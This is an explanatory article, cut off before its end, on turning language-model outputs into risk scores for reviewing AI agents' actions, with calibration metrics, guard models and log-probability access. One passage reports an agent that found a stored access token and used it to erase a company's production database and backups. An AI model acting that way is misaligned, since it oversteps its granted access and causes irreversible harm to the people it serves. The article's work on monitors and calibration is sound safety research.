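# Token-probability and verbalized risk scores from language models

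## What are the two kinds of risk score, and how are they judged?

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that a piece of text, or an action another program is about to take, is harmful. There are two common ways to get one from a language model. A token-probability score is the probability the model assigns to a label such as "unsafe", and a verbalized score is the number the model writes when asked for a score.

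Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that can issue commands to other programs, to free up disk space. The agent proposes deleting old order records but has not checked whether a backup exists. Before the command runs, a second model reviews it. Where its verdict should appear, this model gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 0.82, which is the token-probability score. When asked to state the risk, it writes 30 out of 100, which is the verbalized score. If the company blocks every command that scores above 0.5, it would block the deletion using the first score but allow it using the second.

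*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a second model that reviews each command before an agent runs it. The reviewer receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full details of the proposed command and notes on its effects, and it returns "allow" or "block". A block ends the agent's run. *Safety Sentry* (2026) notes that earlier guards for agents also choose between two answers, and it adds a third, asking the user. A score is more flexible than either scheme because the operator can move the threshold, but the operator needs to know what a score of 0.5 means to judge whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold.

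### Where the probabilities come from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

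$$P(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token-probability score is therefore available whenever the operator has access to the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call it the only confidence signal that exists by construction; a verbalized score requires a prompt. The model also generates the written "30" from token probabilities. It may have given the token "30" a probability of 0.9, but that 0.9 is the chance of writing "30" and doesn't measure the chance of losing the records.

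Each of these probabilities depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call the text before the tokens whose probability they read the "scoring context". In the deletion example, one prompt ends in "Verdict:" and the other asks for a number from 0 to 100, so the two scores differ in scoring context as well as format.

Training also shapes the probabilities. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model does little except continue text. When Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to senators, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences.

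Two stages of that further training matter here, instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict one token at a time, but from examples of requests with good replies. In preference fine-tuning, people compare whole replies, or a reward model trained on people's choices rates them, and the training makes the sort of reply people prefer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form of preference fine-tuning. The training objective for a base model directly favours probabilities that match how often each token actually follows, but a reward for replies people like does not. Published comparisons do not always separate the two stages, because a model labelled "instruct" or "chat" may have gone through one or both.

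A guard model is a language model further trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe. The guards that Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* read a user's message or an assistant's reply and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is unsafe, they usually also name a category of harm. *Safety Sentry* points out that such content guards treat safety as a property of text in isolation. This is a problem for judging the deletion, because the command is the same text whether or not a backup exists.

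### Calibration and ranking

A single deletion cannot show whether 0.82 or 0.30 was the better score. If the records turn out to be lost, that is still consistent with a score of 0.30, which implies a loss in three of ten such cases. Judging a score requires many actions with known outcomes.

People usually want risk scores to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often harm occurs. For example, 80% of the actions scored 0.8 should turn out to be harmful. Developers seldom report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, although the GPT-4 report had included them.

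Take twenty proposed actions. Ten get a score of 0.9, and six of those turn out harmful. The other ten get 0.1, and two of those turn out harmful. The score is too high in one group and too low in the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts one number on this. It sorts the cases into groups of similar score (bins), takes the gap between average score and observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size:

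$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|h_m-s_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $h_m$ is the share of the group's cases that were harmful, and $s_m$ is the group's average score. For the twenty actions, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.1 and each gets half the weight, so ECE is 0.20.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores rank cases, regardless of the size of the scores. The curve plots harmful cases caught against false alarms. The area under it is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The twenty actions include eight harmful and twelve harmless ones, which makes 96 harmful-harmless pairs. The harmful action scores higher in 48 pairs, the two tie in 40, and the harmless action scores higher in 8. The AUROC is therefore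 (48 + 20)/96, or about 0.71. Random scores would average 0.5.

Changing 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.2 makes the scores match the observed frequencies exactly, so ECE falls to zero. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the actions has not changed. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, note that replacing each score with the observed frequency among the cases that share it always produces scores that are calibrated on those cases. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to fix for anyone who has outcome data, but poor ranking is harder to fix because relabelling scores without changing their order does not improve the ranking.

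Zero ECE is also a low bar. Eight of the twenty actions were harmful, so a reviewer that gives every action 0.4 has an ECE of zero and is useless for deciding which ones to block. The Brier score guards against this. It is the average squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and only scores that match the true frequencies minimise it on average.

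| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every action | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The original scores do slightly worse on the Brier score than the constant, even though they contain information about which actions are harmful. Their overconfidence raises the Brier score more than their ranking of the actions lowers it.

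Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all twenty of the original scores go in one bin, the average score is 0.5 and the harm rate is 0.4, so the ECE becomes 0.10. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases. It warns that the result can change a great deal with the number of bins, and recommends also reporting a measure like the Brier score. The usual choice is ten bins of equal width.

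None of these numbers measures how a reviewer performs when false alarms have to be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful cases the reviewer catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. With 1,000 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones, the reviewer may raise ten false alarms; if 40 harmful actions score above that threshold, recall is 40%. Chegini and colleagues argue from chat services, where a filter that wrongly flags a tenth of ordinary queries would degrade the service for millions of users. The requirement is stricter for agents, because if a block ends the run and the errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per step stops about 40% of harmless fifty-step runs.

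For the twenty actions, recall at 1% false positives is zero. No threshold can separate actions with identical scores, so any threshold that catches the six harmful actions in the upper group also flags four of the twelve harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. AUROC can still be respectable when this happens. The problem is especially likely when scores crowd onto a few values near 0 and 1, a pattern known as polarization.

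### Two calculations with one name

Studies use "ECE" for two different calculations. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the measure began with two-class problems, where it compared the score for one class with the frequency of that class, as in the formula above. Later researchers extended it to problems with many classes by comparing the system's confidence in its predicted class with the share of its predictions that were correct. *Classifier Calibration* calls the two calculations binary-ECE and confidence-ECE and shows that they differ even when there are only two classes.

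Cruz and colleagues compute the binary kind. Their formula compares scores with outcomes, although they describe it in terms of confidence and accuracy. Liu and colleagues compute the confidence kind for guard models, and Kim and Kang do the same for question answering, where the only thing to check is whether the model's answer was right.

The difference can be serious for a reviewer of actions, because confidence-ECE can hide a consistent lean towards "safe", an error that a safety team would especially want to catch. Confidence-ECE treats a risk score of 0.1 as a verdict of "safe" with a confidence of 0.9, so it folds the scale at 0.5 and groups scores of 0.1 and 0.9 together. Suppose a reviewer gives ten actions a score of 0.9, all of them harmful, and another ten a score of 0.1, two of them harmful. The reviewer understates the danger in both groups, and binary-ECE is 0.10. But all twenty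 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 and eighteen are correct, so confidence-ECE is zero. As long as the bins on either side of 0.5 mirror each other, folding can only lower the error or leave it unchanged.

AUROC is also used in two ways. Kim and Kang use it for the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On the original twenty actions, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, every verdict has the same confidence, so their AUROC is exactly 0.5. The AUROC for ranking harmful actions above harmless ones is 0.71.

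### What counts as harm

All of these measures need a record of which actions were harmful, and studies obtain that record in very different ways.

Most evidence on guard models comes from tests against annotators' labels. An annotator reads a text and applies a written policy to label it safe or unsafe, and the benchmark treats this label as correct. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models against the labels of twelve public datasets. A score that is calibrated in such a test predicts how often annotators label texts unsafe, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone would have been harmed.

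Other researchers run the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment where nothing of value can break, and look at the consequences. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) placed their guard model in front of agents in two simulated test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and measured how often attacks succeeded and how much useful work the agents still completed. These consequences are much closer to what an operator cares about. But how often harm occurs in a sandbox depends partly on how it was designed, for example on whether it contains a backup.

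Risk scores can also be judged against recorded real outcomes, but this requires a rule about when to record the outcome and what to count. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to The Indian Express, in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system, and used it to erase the data and all backups in nine seconds. The Indian Express reported a partial restoration with significant gaps, while Geo News, in *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, reported that the company recovered its data two days later. Someone recording the outcome on the first day would have written "permanent loss", but after the recovery they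 might have written "two days' outage".

Another drawback of real outcomes is that a blocked action has none. If a guard blocks every action scored above 0.5, the operator learns how often actions below 0.5 do damage, but learns nothing about those above it unless some run anyway. Partly for this reason, the cleanest outcome data in the literature are not about harm. Cruz and colleagues asked models to predict facts about people, such as whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and checked the scores against those people's answers to a US Census Bureau survey.

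Which score looks more accurate can depend on whether the scores are compared with annotators' labels or with actual outcomes. Suppose agents at a hundred companies propose the same deletion in identical words, and thirty of the companies have no backup. An annotator whose policy forbids unchecked deletions marks all hundred unsafe, so the ideal score against those labels is 1, and the token-probability score of 0.82 is fairly close. Only the thirty companies without backups lose data, so the ideal score against data loss is 0.30, which the verbalized score matches exactly. The reviewing model's two scores therefore don't necessarily contradict each other. They might be passable estimates of two different things, whether the annotator would mark the deletion unsafe and whether it would lose data. A study would have to check both labels and outcomes to find out whether real models behave this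 way.

The hundred companies also show why certainty is sometimes a fault. The reviewer's text does not settle whether a backup exists, so even a highly skilled reviewer could not use it to give 1 to the thirty and 0 to the seventy. Cruz and colleagues chose their census questions because the input likewise does not determine the answer. When the input does determine a single right answer to every question, an accurate model needs scores near 0 and 1 to be calibrated, so a habit of giving extreme scores can be mistaken for good judgement.

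### Calibration belongs to a population

Cruz and colleagues define calibration with respect to a population, the full set of cases from which the test cases come. They point out that one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to several populations at once, so their prompts tell the model that the population is US residents who answered a survey in 2018.

The repaired scores of 0.6 and 0.2 were perfectly calibrated on a collection where 40% of actions were harmful. If the same reviewer were used at a company where 1% are harmful, and it still gave 0.6 to three quarters of the harmful actions and one third of the harmless ones, then out of 10,000 actions, 75 harmful and 3,300 harmless ones would get that score. Only about 2% of these are harmful, so a score of 0.6 would overstate the risk nearly thirtyfold, and ECE would rise from zero to 0.325. AUROC would still be 0.71, because it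 compares harmful with harmless cases and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate would also stay the same for this reason.

Test sets for agents often have an unrealistic harm rate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* evaluates on 316 pairs of tasks, each with one benign and one harmful request, so half of the requests are harmful. This is a sensible way to test whether a guard can tell the two apart, but calibration measured on such a set would be a poor guide to calibration in an office where nearly every request is routine.

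Populations can differ in more than their harm rate. Liu and colleagues found that the ECE of one guard, Llama-Guard3, ranged from 7.6% on one set of prompts to 33.4% on another. Scores can also be poorly calibrated within a single population. If a reviewer understates the risk of deletions and overstates the risk of outgoing emails by the same amount, the errors can cancel wherever the two kinds of action share a score. The overall ECE can then look excellent even though every deletion's score is too low. Checking calibration separately for each kind of action would reveal this, if there are enough deletions on record to estimate how often they cause harm.

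## How is a risk score read from token probabilities?

The score of 0.82 for deleting the order records comes from the probabilities of two tokens, "unsafe" and "safe". A program runs the model on a fixed prompt up to the point where the verdict comes next, reads both probabilities there, and divides the probability of "unsafe" by their sum.

The prompt has to make a one-word verdict the natural continuation. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of IBM guard models that use a fixed template. The template tells the model it is a safety agent, presents the message to be judged, defines the risk, and asks whether the message is harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. Keeping the template fixed matters because its wording is part of the context from which the score is computed.

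A guard model is trained to put its verdict first, so the program reads the first token of the reply. A general-purpose model may open with "This command would..." instead. If the operator runs the model on their own machines, the program can start the reply itself, for example with "Verdict:", and read the probabilities of the next token. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did this with three models they asked for ratings, starting each reply with words such as "Rating A:". Where they couldn't rely on a set format, they used the last position in the reply at which the possible ratings together had more than half the probability. If no position qualified, they recorded the lowest rating. That default would be dangerous in a risk scorer whose lowest rating means "harmless", because every reply the program failed to parse would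 count as safe.

At the verdict position the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that "unsafe" gets 0.45, "safe" gets 0.10, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.45. The program drops the other tokens and rescales the two labels so that they add up to 1, which is called renormalizing:

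$$s=\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}+p_{\text{safe}}}=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx 0.82$$

The sum in the softmax cancels out of this fraction, so at a given temperature the score depends only on the gap between the two logits, here about 1.5. The temperature divides all logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits would give a score of 0.95. Wang and colleagues compute their probabilities at a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. Changing the temperature equally for all cases doesn't change the order of their scores, so it affects calibration but not AUROC.

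### What renormalizing hides

The renormalized score doesn't show that the model put nearly half of its probability on neither label. Probabilities of 0.0045 and 0.0010 for the two labels would also give 0.82, although a model with those probabilities would almost never write either label at that position.

The missing 0.45 could belong to the first word of an explanation, to "Unsafe" with a capital letter, or to a request for more information. The model would call the deletion unsafe 90% of the time if all of the missing probability led to replies with that verdict, and 45% of the time if all of it led to replies that call the deletion safe. A company that blocks above 0.5 would block the deletion in the first case and allow it in the second. The sum of the label probabilities, here 0.55, is easy to record next to each score. A low sum suggests that the prompt is not working or that the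 case doesn't fit the two labels.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B to Taiwanese usage and computes its scores from the one token it writes, without renormalizing. The score is the token's probability $p$ if the token is "unsafe" and $1-p$ if it is "safe". This works well when the two labels together have almost all of the probability, as they should in a guard trained to begin its output with one of them.

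Without renormalization, this method can rank actions in the wrong order. In the deletion example, the model would write "unsafe", its more likely label, and the score would be 0.45. If a second action had the reverse probabilities, 0.45 for "safe" and 0.10 for "unsafe", the model would write "safe" and the score would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The second action would then rank as riskier, even though the model leans towards calling it safe. Renormalizing gives the correct order, with scores of 0.82 for the deletion and 0.18 for the second action.

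### Spelling variants and lettered answers

To a language model, "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space can be three different tokens. Padhi and colleagues add up the variants before renormalizing. From the $k$ most probable tokens, with $k$ set to 20, they collect the set $U_k$ of tokens that contain "yes" and the set $S_k$ of tokens that contain "no", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces:

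$$s=\frac{\sum_{t\in U_k}p(t)}{\sum_{t\in U_k}p(t)+\sum_{t\in S_k}p(t)}$$

Including the variants can change the score substantially. Suppose the missing 0.45 in the deletion example included 0.30 for "Safe" and 0.05 for "Unsafe", both capitalized. The totals would then be 0.50 for unsafe and 0.40 for safe, and the score would fall from 0.82 to 0.56.

The matching rule, as Padhi and colleagues state it, counts "Not", "Now" and "Unknown" as "No" if they reach the top 20 tokens. The same rule applied to "safe" and "unsafe" would count every "unsafe" as "safe" too, because "unsafe" contains "safe". Every case without a form of "Yes" in the top 20 gets a score of exactly 0, so the scores can't rank those cases against each other. Padhi and colleagues note that the sum can run over the whole vocabulary instead.

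Granite Guardian also returns a label, which it takes from the first token it writes, and this label can conflict with the score. If the probabilities are 0.35 for "No", 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "yes", the model writes "No" when it picks the most likely token. But the risk score adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes", so it is 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53.

Multiple-choice prompts avoid most of the spelling problem by using letters as labels. Cruz and colleagues list the two possible answers to a census question as A and B, and renormalize over those two letters. Models tend to favour a particular letter or position regardless of the question, so they ask the question in both orders and average the scores. If the deletion scored 0.82 with "unsafe" as answer A and 0.60 with "unsafe" as answer B, the average would be 0.71. Asking twice doubles the number of model calls. The gap of 0.22 is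 worth keeping because it shows how much the score depends on the order of the answers.

### Averaging over rating digits

Instead of a verdict, a prompt can ask for a rating, say from 1 for harmless to 5 for certain harm. Normally the operator would take the digit that the model writes, which is a verbalized score. But the model assigns a probability to each of the five digits, and a program can use all of them. Suppose that the probabilities for the deletion are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05. The most probable rating, the mode, is 3. The expected value, or mean, weights each rating $k$ by its probability:

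$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_k=0.05+0.20+1.35+1.40+0.25=3.25$$

This score is a hybrid of the two kinds, because the model answers with a number but the score is calculated from token probabilities. Its main benefit is finer resolution. An action with probabilities of 0.10, 0.35, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.02 would get a written 3, the same as the deletion, because 3 is the most likely rating for both. Its mean is 2.57, which ranks it below the deletion.

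A mean rating of 3.25 on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes (3.25 − 1)/4, or 0.56, when converted to a scale of 0 to 1. This conversion assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, so that going from 1 to 2 adds as much risk as going from 4 to 5. There is little reason to read 0.56 as a probability unless the prompt defines the ratings as probabilities. Some models also write "10" as two tokens, "1" followed by "0", so on a scale of 1 to 10 a first token of "1" could mean either the lowest rating or the highest.

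Wang and colleagues tested whether the mean is better than the mode at predicting which of two replies people prefer. The judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. The test cases were 2,985 pairs of replies from the RewardBench benchmark and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. The models rated each reply separately from 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, or named the better one, each with and without a short written explanation before the judgment (chain of thought). A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

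The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are not 120 independent tests, since the same four models and two benchmarks appear throughout, but the pattern is fairly consistent. The results for replies rated separately on RewardBench are typical:

| Judge | Chain of thought | Accuracy with mode | Accuracy with mean | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.039 |
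| GPT-4o | no | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.101 |

The last column gives the average standard deviation of the rating probabilities after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without chain of thought, Llama-3.1-8B gave both replies the same most probable rating in 35% of the pairs, and in those pairs the mean picked the preferred reply 69% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties should add 0.35 × 0.19, or about 6.7 percentage points, to accuracy. The actual gain was 7.1 points. When the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. When GPT-4o rated replies on a scale of 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, its modes tied slightly more often and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

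The mean also had a lower squared error, which is the Brier score for pairs with a unanimous preference. On RewardBench without chain of thought, the error fell from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Averaging probabilities before choosing a winner also helped with order effects. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B pick the better of two replies, with ties allowed, and ran it once with each reply first. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they picked a winner in each run and then combined the two picks, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from the two runs and then picked a winner. If the model changes its pick when the order changes, the two picks cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

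Chain of thought narrowed the spread of the ratings for every judge and format that Wang and colleagues report. Their explanation is that the model commits itself to one line of reasoning and then rates in agreement with it. If $r$ stands for the reasoning that the model might write about a case $x$, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,r)$$

The program receives only one term of this sum. Suppose half of the possible explanations of the deletion focus on the missing backup check and lead to 0.98, while the other half focus on the user's request and lead to 0.06. The average is 0.52, but any single run gives a score close to 0 or 1.

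Whether chain of thought hurts accuracy depends on the model and the task. When judges rated RewardBench replies separately, dropping chain of thought raised the accuracy of the mean score by 6.5 points on average across the four judges, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o. The smaller models usually did worse without it when choosing the better of two replies. Wang and colleagues tried only one chain-of-thought prompt for each format and did not average over several runs, which would have recovered some of the lost spread. None of the four judges is a recent model.

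The gains were smaller in RewardBench's safety section, the part most relevant to risk scoring. Without chain of thought, and with replies rated separately, using the mean raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7% for GPT-4o and from 78.2% to 80.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. With chain of thought, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.2% to 73.0%. Even in this section, the judges were predicting which of two replies was preferred, not whether an action would cause harm. The resolution argument probably also applies to agents' actions, since tied scores are a problem for any threshold, but the size of the gain may differ.

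### What the number measures

A renormalized score of 0.82 means that if the model ran many times from this exact prompt at a temperature of 1, and only the replies with one of the two labels at the verdict position counted, about 82% of them would say "unsafe". It is a fact about the model's writing. For it to be the probability of harm as well, it is enough that three equalities hold for the text $x$ that the reviewer sees:

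$$s(x)=P_{\text{train}}(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=P_{\text{use}}(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=P_{\text{use}}(\text{harm}\mid x)$$

The first equality says that the score matches how often the label "unsafe" went with such texts in training. Guard models have some claim to this. Their training minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the model according to how little probability it gave the correct label. If a share $\pi$ of the training cases with text $x$ carry the label "unsafe", the average loss on them is

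$$-\pi\log s-(1-\pi)\log(1-s)$$

and this is smallest when $s=\pi$. In practice the same text hardly ever occurs twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and it may do so badly. A general-purpose chat model has a weaker claim, because its developers may never have trained it on verdicts of this sort, and preference fine-tuning does not aim at matching frequencies.

The second equality requires the cases in use to resemble those in training, including in the share that are unsafe. Chu and colleagues trained one version of their guard on data in which 7.18% of the prompts were unsafe and another on data in which half were. Suppose the second version had learned its training data perfectly and gave some text a score of 0.82, which is odds of about 4.56 to 1. If safe and unsafe texts each looked the same as in training but only 7.18% of texts were unsafe, the odds would fall to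 4.56 × 0.0718/0.9282, or about 0.35 to 1, and the correct score would be 0.26.

The test results are in the expected direction. The version trained on balanced data wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe prompts, compared with 0.2% for the other version, and it caught slightly more of the unsafe ones. But this is weak evidence about the harm rate, because the test had only 665 prompts, a fifth of them unsafe, so the difference is about five false alarms against one. The balanced training set was also only a seventh of the size of the other.

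The third equality requires the label "unsafe" to record actual harm, but the labels usually used to train guards don't. For example, Padhi and colleagues had three people judge each prompt-reply pair against written guidelines, and added synthetic examples. For an agent's commands, the labels would have to record what happened after each command ran.

Calibration requires a little less than these equalities, since errors on different texts can cancel out. A score can also be useful without being a probability of harm. Padhi and colleagues used an early version of Granite Guardian to choose 1,000 examples for further annotation, favouring those with scores near 0.5. For that purpose, the scores only had to identify which cases were difficult for the model.

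### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read the probability of every token. Granite Guardian, Llama Guard and the three smaller judges in the study by Wang and colleagues are all open-weight. Customers of a hosted model get only the probabilities the provider chooses to return, usually as natural logarithms, called log probabilities. A log probability of −0.80 corresponds to a probability of 0.45.

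OpenAI offers log probabilities for only some models. GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it was released, does not support them, according to the 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The same entry states that users cannot set a custom temperature or turn off reasoning, so the model always reasons before it gives a verdict. The entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol do not mention log probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available parameters differ between models, especially for newer reasoning models.

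User reports suggest that support is uneven among older models too. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano accepts requests for the 20 most probable tokens. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the same request to work with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.4 mini, even with reasoning switched off, and complained of getting no useful error message. These are individual tests, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

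Whether a customer can get log probabilities from Google's Gemini models depends on the interface they use. In the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them through the interface that imitates OpenAI's. An undated reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them, but did not cover Gemini's own interface.

If a service returns only the top 20 tokens, a label outside them has a probability between zero and that of the twentieth token. This uncertainty barely affects the score when the other label has a probability of 0.99, but it can leave the score largely undetermined when neither label is likely.

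An operator without access to token probabilities can still estimate the score by running the model repeatedly and counting verdicts. If the true score is 0.82, 100 runs that each end in a verdict give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.04. When the model reasons before giving its verdict, counting has the advantage of averaging over the different lines of reasoning. But it requires a hundred calls for every action, and that is still too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

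## Where does a stated risk number come from?

A company without access to token probabilities can ask the reviewing model to write a risk score. This takes one call instead of the hundred needed to count verdicts, and it works with any model that follows the instruction. In the deletion example, the model wrote 30 out of 100, but a differently worded request might have produced a different number for the same command.

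### Ways of asking

The request sets a scale, which can be a probability from 0 to 1, a score from 0 to 100, a single digit or a list of phrases. Phrases have to be converted to numbers, and the conversion rule affects the score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offers seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaces them evenly from 0 to 1, so "somewhat low" becomes 0.33. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) offers ten phrases, each standing for a range, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Replacing each range with its midpoint limits the score to at most 0.95.

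The prompt also determines when the model gives its number. Cacioli's numeric prompt asks for an answer and then a percentage in the same reply, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for the percentage once the answer is already in the conversation. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, ask for the number before the model has solved the problem, or tell it not to solve the problem at all. If a reviewer gives its verdict first, the verdict is part of the text from which it produces the number, so a model that has just written "safe" will probably give a number that fits.

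Small models can be very sensitive to the prompt format. Five of the models Cacioli tested answered 59–76% of trivia questions correctly with the numeric prompt, but only 0.2–4.2% with the ten-phrase prompt. This may be because the ten-phrase prompt tells the model to rate "the answer above" without asking for an answer. Anyone who adds a confidence question to a working reviewer should therefore check that its verdicts haven't changed.

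### What the program reads

The model generates a stated number from token probabilities, like any other text. Let $r$ be a prompt about the deletion that ends in "Risk from 0 to 100:". If the program always picks the most probable number $n$, the stated score is

$$s_{\text{stated}}=\frac{1}{100}\,\underset{n}{\arg\max}\;P(n\mid r)$$

The stated score is the number to which the model assigns the highest probability. The size of that probability doesn't affect the score, whereas the token-probability score is calculated from the size of a probability.

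The two prompts also contain different questions, one about the label and one about the chance of harm, so scores of 0.82 and 0.30 for the same deletion do not necessarily contradict each other.

Researchers sometimes also read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compute the log probability of every percentage from 0 to 100, rather than letting the model write one freely. From each, they subtract the percentage's log probability in a prompt without the question, to correct for a bias towards shorter labels, and then take the percentage with the highest result. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) grouped the probabilities of the confidence digits into low, middle and high. In the model they started from, most of the probability was on the high digits whether the answer was right or wrong.

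### From confidence to risk

Most studies ask how confident the model is in its answer. A risk score has to be about harm, so the program must take the verdict into account. If $c$ is the stated confidence and there are only two possible verdicts, then

$$s=\begin{cases}c & \text{if the verdict is "unsafe"}\\ 1-c & \text{if the verdict is "safe"}\end{cases}$$

| What the model writes | Risk score |
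|---|---|
| Risk: 30 out of 100 | 0.30 |
| Risk: 6 out of 20 | 0.30 |
| Risk: somewhat low (of seven phrases) | 0.33 |
| Unsafe, 90% confident | 0.90 |
| Safe, 90% confident | 0.10 |
| Safe, 30% confident | 0.70 |

The reply in the last row contradicts itself, since a model only 30% confident in "safe" should have chosen "unsafe". Such replies are worth logging instead of converting silently. The formula also fails for a guard with a third option such as asking the user, because 90% confidence in "allow" doesn't determine how the other 10% divides between "block" and "ask".

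Even with two labels, the conversion assumes that the model's confidence in "safe" and its confidence in "unsafe" would add up to 100%, but stated confidences often don't. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four answers to a multiple-choice question as the model's own and asked about them one at a time, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. Similarly, a reviewer might give 90% for "safe" and, if asked separately, 60% for "unsafe". Its risk score would then be 0.10 or 0.60, depending on which question the company asked. Asking both questions and dividing the "unsafe" confidence by the total gives 60/150, or 0.40, but requires a second call.

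"Safe, 90% confident" is also ambiguous. It could mean a 10% chance of losing the records, or 90% certainty that company policy permits the deletion. Asking the model for the probability that the records will be lost avoids both the ambiguity and the conversion.

### Crowding at the top of the scale

Stated confidences are usually high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies to each of a large set of maths problems from three models that reason in writing before they answer (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). The models had not yet been trained to state accurate confidences. Their stated confidences clustered at a few high values, even when the answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of all replies gave a confidence below 0.5.

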